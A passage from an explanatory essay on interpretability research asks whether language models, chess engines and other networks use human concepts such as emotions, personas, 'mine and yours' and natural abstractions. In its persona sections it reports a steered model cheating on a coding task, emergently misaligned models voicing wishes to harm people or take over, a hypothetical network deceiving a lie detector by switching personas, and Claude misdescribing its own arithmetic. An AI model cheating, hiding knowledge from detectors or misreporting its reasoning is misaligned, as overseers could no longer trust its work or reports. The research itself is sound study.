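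Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested the first of these with static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence, calculated from the words that tend to occur near it. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions, written by another model under the same instructions. Averaging the vectors of all the words in a story, which ignores word order, was enough to identify the emotion in 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with 8% for guessing.

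The stories weren't allowed to use the emotion word, but they still contained words that often appear with it. The Anthropic team's sample story for "desperate" is about a man who has lost his job, whose wife has left him and who is about to be arrested. Words associated with such troubles often occur near "desperate" in other texts, so successfully decoding the emotion from the stories is weak evidence that a model has a concept of desperation. Barenholtz accepts that this objection doesn't apply to steering, or to tests like the one with different doses of Tylenol, where almost all the words stay the same. The case for the emotion vectors therefore has to depend mainly on those experiments.

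Vocabulary might also explain the effects of steering. Sun and colleagues point out that many kinds of reply depend on a few characteristic words, such as "sorry" or "sure", which differ in valence and arousal. Adding an emotion vector could directly make some of these words more likely, and the rest of the reply would follow from them. This may well account for part of the effect, but it is harder to apply to one of the Anthropic team's examples, in which adding a desperation vector led Claude to cheat on a programming task while its written reasoning showed no sign of emotion.

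*Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) came closer to deriving the groups from the networks themselves. The researchers gave seven open models, with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, 36,308 Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. A standard program sorted each model's activations into groups without using the labels. The researchers tried every number of groups from 2 to 35 and measured how compact and well separated the groups were. Two groups gave the clearest separation in all seven models. These two groups largely matched the division between positive and negative emotions, with a balanced accuracy of 78% to 84%.

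The models still represented finer distinctions. When the program made 28 groups, two comments with the same label landed in the same group 14% to 18% of the time, compared with 5% to 6% for different emotions of the same family, such as fear and nervousness, and about 3% for emotions from different families. Linear probes could also recover much of the information about the 28 labels. So these models have the information to tell fear from nervousness, but they separate the two much less sharply than they separate good from bad.

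People also distinguish pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, and their own labels for these comments fall into similar broad groups, so the result doesn't show that the models divide emotions in an inhuman way. Before recording the activations, Iyer and colleagues asked the models to identify the emotion in each comment. They chose this setup because it suited the 28 labels best in an early trial, which makes the coarse result more convincing. But it also directed the models towards emotion, so the study can't show whether emotion is a major division when a model is doing something else.

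The most direct test would combine the two approaches. Researchers could find, without using labels, the directions along which a model's activations vary most on emotional text, then steer with both these and the named vectors. If the unnamed directions predicted and changed behaviour better, the human words would only roughly match the model's own categories. If named vectors such as "desperate" and "calm" did at least as well, that would be strong evidence that the model's categories match the human ones.

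### The character and the network behind it

Human terms might fit a language model's behaviour without fitting the network that produces it. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a network learns to simulate many characters, or personas, as it learns to predict text. These include real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Developers then train the network further to give the replies they want, which refines one persona, the Assistant. The paper compares the network to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. A novelist can write a jealous husband convincingly without being jealous, and similarly the Assistant's psychology need not be the network's.

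On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network gives a 98% chance to the Assistant's being helpful and 2% to its being malicious. A helpful character would slip a security flaw into a user's program once in 100 times, and a malicious one would do so half the time. After training on one example of such a flaw, the probability of malice is:

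(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51

A second example raises the probability that the character is malicious to 98%. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code also produced statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world in unrelated conversations. If the user asks for insecure code, though, a helpful character would supply it as readily as a malicious one, so the probability should hardly change. Consistent with this, models trained on the same code do not become broadly malicious when the training prompts ask for insecure code.

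The explanation is a little too easy to give after seeing the result. Many well-meaning programmers write insecure code through carelessness, and the formula would predict no change if it were given different numbers. Other cases leave less room to adjust the numbers to fit the result. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. The bird names don't imply anything about the number of states, but a person living in that period could have used those names and believed there were 38 states.

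Assistants also describe themselves in ways that would fit a human character. Claude has referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and while running a vending machine business, it told a customer that it was wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A developer would have little apparent reason to train a model to describe itself this way.

### What researchers have found inside

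Some of the evidence comes from persona vectors, directions in a network's activations that correspond to character traits. To make one, researchers prompt a model to display a trait, such as malice or flattery, then prompt it to suppress that trait, and take the difference between the activations in the two cases. Steering the model with the vector strengthens or weakens the trait. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) stresses that experimenters construct such a vector from a contrast they have selected. It is not a complete character, and like the emotion vectors, it depends on a list that people drew up.

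A study of emergent misalignment by Wang and colleagues partly avoids this problem. They compared a model before and after the harmful training using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features without predefined concepts. The feature that best controlled the misbehaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The researchers named the feature after finding it, so this is better evidence of a distinction the network itself makes.

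Other evidence suggests that the Assistant draws on representations the model learned before it was trained to be an Assistant. Lu and colleagues had three models answer questions as 275 different characters, such as a librarian, a ghost and a demon. The direction along which the activations differed most ran from roles like the Assistant to fantastical ones. Applying this direction to versions of the models that had only learned to predict text also promoted helpful human characters. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude before and after its training as an Assistant, using the same emotion vectors for both. After the training, the vectors for "brooding" and "gloomy" were more active, and those for "playful" and "spiteful" were less active. These changes were much the same on neutral and distressing prompts, as one would expect if the training had adjusted a character's temperament.

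Marks and colleagues admit that this evidence may be one-sided. Features that a network learned from human text could be easier to interpret than those it acquires in later training, in which case researchers would mostly find the features that support the theory. Researchers have found some new features by comparing models before and after this training, although these made up less than 1% of the features in one study.

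### Behaviour that fits the theory badly

Assistants sometimes behave in ways that no human character would. A model good at mathematics may claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, answered that it was not, and then corrected itself. Strings of near-gibberish can also make a model do things that its developers trained it not to do, and it seems very unlikely that these strings carry any information about the Assistant's character.

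Marks and colleagues think that in all these cases the network is simulating the Assistant badly. An author who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write an expert who gets it wrong, and an actor with contradictory directions may give an incoherent performance. They compare the gibberish to the speech of an intoxicated character. These explanations are plausible, but if every strange act is treated as a bad performance, no behaviour could count against the theory. To keep it testable, its defenders would have to predict which mistakes a network of a given ability will make.

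### Might the network have aims of its own?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only thing in the system that pursues goals. In one picture, the network is a shoggoth, an alien monster that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off to pursue its own goals. In the opposite picture, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation in which the Assistant lives, and it has no goals of its own. An intermediate picture is a router, a simple mechanism that selects which character should speak.

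Even a router, which selects the character a network plays, could make the system deceptive without any character being deceptive. For example, a network might be able to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. If its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth in saying he didn't know. A lie detector that tests for a character's intention to deceive would not detect one, even though the network has the information.

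In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's unfinished message instead of speaking as the Assistant. In the message, the user offered it a harmless task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails, then began to report the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same bias towards the preferred task appeared across many variations. Before its training as an Assistant, the model gave each result a probability of about 50%.

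This could mean that the network itself has acquired preferences, as the shoggoth picture suggests. It could also mean that the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters, or that the network has learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. But if Claude receives a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it may continue the text as if it were part of a computer file. That is easier to explain as prediction than as the work of a hidden agent. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence is conclusive. They expect that much longer training on tasks rather than text could give networks aims that belong to no character.

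### Which entity has the states?

If researchers find a preference or a fear inside a language model, they still have to work out what it belongs to. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider several candidates. The network's weights are a poor candidate because the same weights produce very different behaviour in different conversations. A particular computer is no better, since one computer may handle many conversations at once and several computers may share a single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin therefore take seriously the virtual instance, which is the network as it runs in one conversation, regardless of the hardware.

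They add two candidates based on personas. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation during which one persona is active, so a conversation that drifts from the helpful Assistant to a malicious character contains two minds, one after the other. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms that operate whenever a particular persona is active, so the same mind appears in every conversation with that persona.

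The strongest reason to consider personas is that some internal states seem to depend on them. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. When the model is its usual Assistant, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but when the model plays an evil persona, it becomes strongly active for the phishing email. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction for truth also depends on the persona. A truth probe may therefore detect what the current character takes to be true, and the network might have no opinion apart from those of its characters.

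A model that plays Charles Darwin convincingly mostly keeps its usual representations of what is true, whereas emergent misalignment changes them more broadly. Researchers could use this difference to distinguish a superficial performance from a real change of persona. The persona views also require personas to have fairly clear boundaries, and Beckmann and Butlin describe the evidence for such boundaries as partial.

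Their own experiments make the persona views harder to defend. They used a conversation that gradually leads Qwen 3 32B to present itself as a conscious being. When they kept the model close to its usual Assistant persona while it wrote its replies, its activations while reading the user's messages barely changed. The persona thus seems to be active only while the model writes. In another test, they altered the information the network had stored from its own earlier replies but left the text unchanged. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times without the alteration and a "language model" all ten times with it.

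A persona carries over from one reply to the next through stored activations, but with gaps whenever the user speaks. Someone who holds the instance-persona view must accept either that a mind can continue to exist while its persona is inactive, or that it stops and starts with every message. The virtual instance has no such gaps. The virtual-instance view also explains why a new persona can still draw on what the old one said and planned, much as a man whose character changes after a brain injury keeps his memories. Its weakness is that a single conversation can contain contradictory preferences, which makes it hard to say which preferences to attribute to the virtual instance.

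## Do networks use concepts that people have no words for?

Most of the studies of emotion and character began with human words, so they could find only what those words describe. A network may also use a concept that nobody thought to look for. People may already have a word for it, may have no word but be able to learn it from examples, or may be unable to understand it at all. Researchers have examined these possibilities most closely in networks that do arithmetic or play board games, where answers are easy to check.

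### Adding by turning

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to do arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours instead of 12. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, it had to add them and subtract 113 if the total reached 113. During training it saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but did badly on the rest at first, and it took about 10,000 passes through the data to become almost perfect on them. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

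The researchers were surprised to find that activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased, where one might expect to find the total or a signal that it had reached 113. The network represents each number as an angle. For a number a, it stores cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle at angle wa. Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the point goes round the circle as a runs from 0 to 113.

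Adding b then means turning the point by a further angle wb. Write A for wa and B for wb. The original point is cos A to the right and sin A up. A turn by B moves the direction "right", (1, 0), to (cos B, sin B), and the direction "up", (0, 1), to (−sin B, cos B). The point therefore moves to:

cos A (cos B, sin B) + sin A (−sin B, cos B)

Its angle is now A + B, so its coordinates are also the cosine and sine of A + B. Matching the two descriptions gives:

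cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) sin(wb) + sin(wa) cos(wb)

The middle of the network computes these products and combines them. The last step gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, that happens only if a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which makes c the right answer.

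The method also works on an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. The hour 9 is at 270 degrees, which has a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1, and 5 is at 150 degrees, which has a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5. For 9 + 5, the formulas give a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of 0 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.87) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbors 1 and 3 each get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

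The right answer leads its neighbours by only 0.13, and the lead would be far smaller on a clock with 113 hours. The trained network increases this lead by adding up the scores from five frequencies. If the clock had a second circle on which each hour was 150 degrees, the answers 1 and 3 would score −0.87 there, and their totals would fall to 0. The right answer would total 2, and no wrong answer would total more than 1.

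Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing the network's outputs with a weighted sum of the five cosines. The sum explained 95% of the variation in the original outputs and gave slightly better predictions. They also found that removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others improved its performance a little. So the network relies on the waves to answer, which decoding them alone would not have shown.

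Other networks have since learned similar methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures combines waves using the same formulas. But the task may not require this method. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that researchers have found other algorithms in networks without attention, the component that combines information from different positions in the input.

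People can understand this method. Mathematicians knew the formulas long before there were computers, and a child who moves a clock's hour hand to find the time five hours after nine is adding by rotation. But people had no reason to expect the method in a network trained only on pairs of numbers and their answers.

### Two paths to 95

Language models also do addition, and they learn from text that includes people's explanations of how to do it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) considers two ways Claude 3.5 Haiku might work out 36 + 59 without writing down the steps. The model might have memorised a large table of sums, or it might use the method taught in school, adding the last digits, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

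The researchers traced which features influenced which others and found two parallel paths. One uses the rough sizes of the numbers and estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 activates features for numbers ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be rough, because anything between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer.

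The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in text that contains no sums. In one example, the model was completing a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two 9s, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature determines the last digit.

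These experiments are good evidence that the last-digit path exists and affects the answer. But Anthropic says that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the patterns it finds may come from the tools themselves.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the one, and added the tens, but they had found no such procedure in its computation. They think the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without that guide.

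Combining the two paths is an unusual way to add, but each path is familiar. Shoppers estimate the cost of a basket of goods, and schoolchildren memorise that 6 and 9 make 15. English has no single word for a feature that means "something near 36 plus something near 60", but the phrase describes it well enough. The model also gives a false account of its method, which might still seem to set it apart from people, who presumably know how they reached an answer.

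### How well people explain themselves

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their own studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

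In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first example that came to mind in various categories, such as detergents. Across eight pairs, memorising the pair doubled the chance of a related answer, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Most students could still remember the pairs, but when asked why they had said "Tide", they gave reasons such as their mother using it.

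Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people work out their reasons from general ideas about what causes what. If so, an outsider with the same ideas should give the same explanation, as happened in one study. Students read an episode from a novel in which a baby drowns, with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description did not detectably change how moving they found the episode, but 86% of those who had read it said it had made the episode more moving. Students who had read the version without the description predicted that it would have almost the same effect. Claude's account of how it adds numbers is also what an outsider would guess.

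Nisbett and Wilson's evidence is limited because they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they report that they were no better than their subjects at predicting what would have an effect. They accept that people identify the real cause correctly when it is obvious and plausible. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe the article's legacy as mixed, because it was very widely cited but no research programme continued its work. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the sceptical reading of the stocking study is mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper could, for instance, be right that the last pair seemed softest without knowing that its position made it seem so.

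Even with these limits, a mismatch between a system's explanation and its internal process is poor evidence that the process is inhuman, because people's explanations can also differ from what happened inside them. Asking a model which concepts it uses will therefore not reliably reveal them, so researchers have to look for them in other ways.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Researchers can also miss a simple concept by testing for the wrong one. Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. One player has black discs and the other white, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs to their colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) examined Othello-GPT, a small language model that had learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given the rules or any indication that there was a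 board.

The study used probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes could recover the board accurately but linear probes could not, which suggested that the network represented the board in a complicated way. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead used probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The table shows the accuracy of each kind of probe at its best layer.

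| Probe | Categories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is m × t, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe for colour can add m and t but cannot multiply them, so it fails even if the network stores both numbers in the simplest possible way. A nonlinear probe succeeds because it can multiply them.

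*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the test on the same network. Its linear probe for colour was 74.5% accurate, no better than predictions based only on where discs had been placed. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" was 98.6% accurate.

To check that the network used these categories, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg steered it along the directions their probes had found. In 1,000 test positions, they tried to make the network treat one disc as belonging to the other player, then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Steering reduced the average number of errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, from 2.72 to 0.10. Steering the network to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

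However, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes settled on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could first read the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. By then most squares are full and most empty ones are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut, such as checking whether an empty square has the opponent's discs around it. The network also tracked which discs had just turned over, which the researchers had not expected.

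Features like these appear in other networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) compared several language models trained on Othello and found that they learned surprisingly similar board features.

People already had the words "mine" and "yours", which are among the first that children learn. These labels also suit the task better than colours do, because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players. The researchers who used "black" and "white" had described the board as a spectator would see it.

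Researchers could make the same mistake with psychological concepts. Claude's emotion vectors, for example, distinguished the current speaker from the other party, rather than the Assistant from the user. A linear probe for "the user is afraid", trained on messages from both sides, could therefore do badly for the same reason as the probe for white discs. Someone who saw only the poor result might conclude that the model had no concept of the user being afraid, or only a very strange one.

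### Chess ideas without names

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became much stronger than any human player. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its activations. Many of these concepts became recoverable at around the point in training when its knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. People and AlphaZero presumably arrived at some of the same distinctions because those distinctions help win games.

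That study mostly looked for concepts people already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lacked. They expected AlphaZero to have such concepts and strong players to be able to learn some of them.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones that it had considered and rejected. For each candidate concept they looked for a vector v that gave the preferred continuation a higher score at every step:

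v·z⁺ > v·z⁻

Here z⁺ is the activation for a position in the preferred continuation, and z⁻ is the activation for the matching position in a rejected one. The researchers also made v as sparse as they could to exclude irrelevant information. A vector that meets these conditions represents something AlphaZero's plan increases, and the researchers don't have to specify what that is beforehand.

Most of the vectors were of little use, so the researchers applied two filters. They first tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions involving the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others, and this filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept a concept only if its vector could be rebuilt better from the activations for AlphaZero's games than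 from those for grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of those left.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers never named or described the concepts to the players.

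| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and together they went from 25% correct to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

The study had four players and about a hundred answers, so it shows that such teaching can work but not how well. Schut and colleagues point out that some puzzles may have been harder than others, and that the players may just have learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped rule this out. The researchers did make that comparison with the pupil networks, which improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

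The concepts are hard to name, as two puzzles based on one of them show. In the first, a grandmaster put a bishop on a good central square, as most strong players would. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, which invited Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad exchange, and still have the better position. In the second, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared the sacrifice of a pawn in front of its own king.

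The grandmaster missed both ideas and solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, but solved two of four new ones after studying the solutions. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces, and admit that this may not capture it fully. They also say that the connection between the two puzzles may not be immediately clear.

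Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, but AlphaZero combines and times these ideas in new ways. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn to associate certain ideas with certain kinds of position, whereas AlphaZero relies less on the usual values of the pieces and switches more easily between the two sides of the board. The concepts that the grandmasters learned therefore had no name, but people could understand them. The five concepts on which the grandmasters did not improve may be harder for people to grasp, but with only four puzzles before and four or fewer after, the lack of improvement could also be due to chance.

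### Concepts that nobody can learn

The AlphaZero study could not have found every kind of concept, because it looked only for sparse linear vectors and discarded any concept that the pupil network failed to learn. It would probably have missed a concept that is spread across many directions, or one that makes sense only together with many other concepts.

A newer study by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, suggests that networks may use many concepts that people have no words for. They examined a network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, and they describe the representations there as "alien".

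The fall in accuracy shows that human chess concepts become harder to read from the network, but it does not show what replaces them. Deeper layers have to produce a move, so they may drop information that the network has already used. They may also contain concepts that people could understand but the researchers did not test for. The linear probes for black and white did badly at every layer of Othello-GPT, even though the network represented the board in terms that any player would recognise.

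In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define "Explanatory Optimism" as the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise to new cases. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the conjecture is true. The arithmetic and Othello results support it, and so do most of the chess concepts that the grandmasters tried to learn. But these are the cases that researchers managed to explain, and researchers are less likely to publish failed attempts to understand a network.

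A concept that nobody could learn would be hard to recognise. It would be among the things researchers had failed to explain, like the part of Claude's computation that Anthropic's method does not capture, and a simple concept that nobody had thought of yet would look the same. Researchers can explain or teach a concept to show that people can understand it, as Schut and colleagues tried to do, but no number of failed attempts would prove that people cannot.

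## Do networks come to share human concepts as they improve?

Concepts that people cannot learn would be less worrying if networks came to use human concepts as they improved. Some researchers expect this because people and networks learn about the same world. Others expect networks to move away from human concepts once they outperform people at a task.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

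Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained for different purposes on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. A photograph of a cat on a sofa and the words "a cat on a sofa" are like two shadows of one scene, so a network trained on images and one trained on text should come to treat the same pairs of scenes as similar.

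To test whether networks become more alike as they improve, Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, then the pictures whose captions the language model represented most similarly to the original caption. The score is the fraction of items that appear on both lists, so three shared items out of ten gives 0.3. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also represented pictures more similarly to one another.

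Agreement between language and vision reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a lot. With lists of ten neighbours drawn from 1,024 items, two unrelated layers would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, on average, so 0.16 is far above chance, but most of the neighbours differ.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result about an idealised world. Some networks learn which observations tend to occur together, and for these the similarity of observations a and b approaches, up to a constant:

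log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If a and b occur together four times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is log 4. When every event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events produce the same image or the same sentence, the probabilities are the same for images as for sentences, so the similarities must be the same too. Colours come close to this ideal, since networks that learn from text and networks that learn from images both arrange colours roughly as people perceive them.

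Huh and colleagues hypothesize that networks represent things more alike as they improve, but they set limits on this claim. They accept that two networks cannot converge on information that only one of them receives, and ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also exclude systems built for a single purpose, which may do better with shortcuts. The hypothesis would be wrong if, among general-purpose networks with access to the same information, the better ones were no more alike than the worse ones.

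### Correcting the measurements

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large networks can score highly on similarity even when they have nothing in common. Many measures of overall similarity give higher scores when activations contain more numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

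Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which caption went with which picture and recalculating the scores many times. They set the new zero at the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. If that level is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.2. The correction lowered the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks become more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

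Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction for choosing the best layer can itself remove the overall trend. They regard overall convergence as an open question.

Even real agreement can arise without learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an overall similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. The untrained models had learned no concepts, so their similarity must come from their design and their shared inputs. The trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

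### Natural abstractions

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) thinks that, for most things in the world, only a small amount of information about them matters far away. For example, a box of gas contains a vast number of molecules, but someone predicting how it will affect a thermometer across the room needs to know little more than its temperature. The hypothesis is that most human concepts summarise the information that matters far away, and that many kinds of learner will find roughly the same summaries.

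*Natural Latents* (2025) states conditions under which two learners can be sure of translating each other's concepts. Suppose someone tosses an unfair coin thousands of times and divides the tosses into two large batches. The coin's bias has two useful properties: anyone who knows it learns nothing more about one batch from seeing the other, and either batch alone is enough to work it out almost exactly.

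If two learners have summaries A and B that both have these properties exactly, each summary determines the other. B can be computed from either batch, and the two results always match. Given A, the batches are independent, so the two results are too. Independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so A determines B. By the same reasoning, B determines A. The learners therefore have the same concept of the bias, even if they use different words or numbers for it.

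This doesn't show that such summaries exist for most things, or that learners will use them. The hypothesis would fail if detailed simulations showed that distant effects usually depend on a lot of local detail, or if successful learners in the same surroundings relied on summaries that nobody could translate. Wentworth hopes to test it by building an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would identify the abstractions in an environment.

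A missing concept would not refute the hypothesis. In the discussion under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth describes islanders near the equator who never see snow and have no concept of it. The claim is that two people who do have an intuitive concept of snow will not have very slightly different ones.

One reader objected that this is more plausible for trees than for justice, because human ideas of justice depend on instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. Another described traditional Polynesian navigators, who keep track of a voyage by imagining how a third island moves against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was a refuge for emergencies, although it might not exist. People with the same kind of brain, sailing the same sea, developed concepts that outsiders found very hard to follow, which suggests that more than one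 summary of the same world can be useful.

Other learners may still acquire concepts like justice, because people act on those concepts. Anyone who wants to predict what a court will do has to know what people consider just, wherever that idea came from. Wentworth accepts this point. It also applies to the concepts of fear and belief, which help a language model predict what people write.

### Picking the odd one out

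Neither hypothesis is directly about people, so researchers also compare networks with human judgements. In the odd-one-out task, people see three objects and choose the one least like the other two. A public dataset contains 4.7 million of these choices, covering 1,854 objects. For a network, researchers use its activations to calculate how similar each pair of objects is, and the object left out of the most similar pair counts as the odd one out.

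Suppose a network stores two numbers for each object, one for being a fruit and one for being round. An apple is (1, 1), a tennis ball (0, 1) and a banana (1, 0). If the network gives "fruit" double weight, the apple becomes (2, 1) and the banana (2, 0). Their dot product is 4, while that of the apple and the ball is 1, so the ball is the odd one out. If another network doubles "round" instead, the banana is the odd one out. Both networks have the same two concepts but weigh them differently.

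In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) found a difference of this kind in VGG-16, an image classifier. Its similarity scores correlated with human ones at 0.55. They summarised the human choices with 68 dimensions and the network's with 70, then had people judge what each dimension captured. The human dimensions mostly concerned what an object is, such as food or an animal. More of the network's dimensions concerned how an object looks, or mixed the two.

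An earlier study, *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), found that a vision network's size and design had essentially no effect on its agreement with people, whereas the training data and training task mattered much more. The networks represented food and animals well but did badly on royal and sports-related objects. A linear transformation, which can change the weights of existing features, improved agreement substantially, even on judgements from other datasets. Some of the disagreement therefore came from how much weight the networks gave to features they already had, as with the apple and the ball.

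But the result depends on what people are doing. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) had people learn categories and rewards from pictures they had not seen before. How well vision models predicted people's choices correlated with model size (0.48) and with the number of training images (0.52). Models that other researchers had deliberately made more human-like did not consistently predict the choices better.

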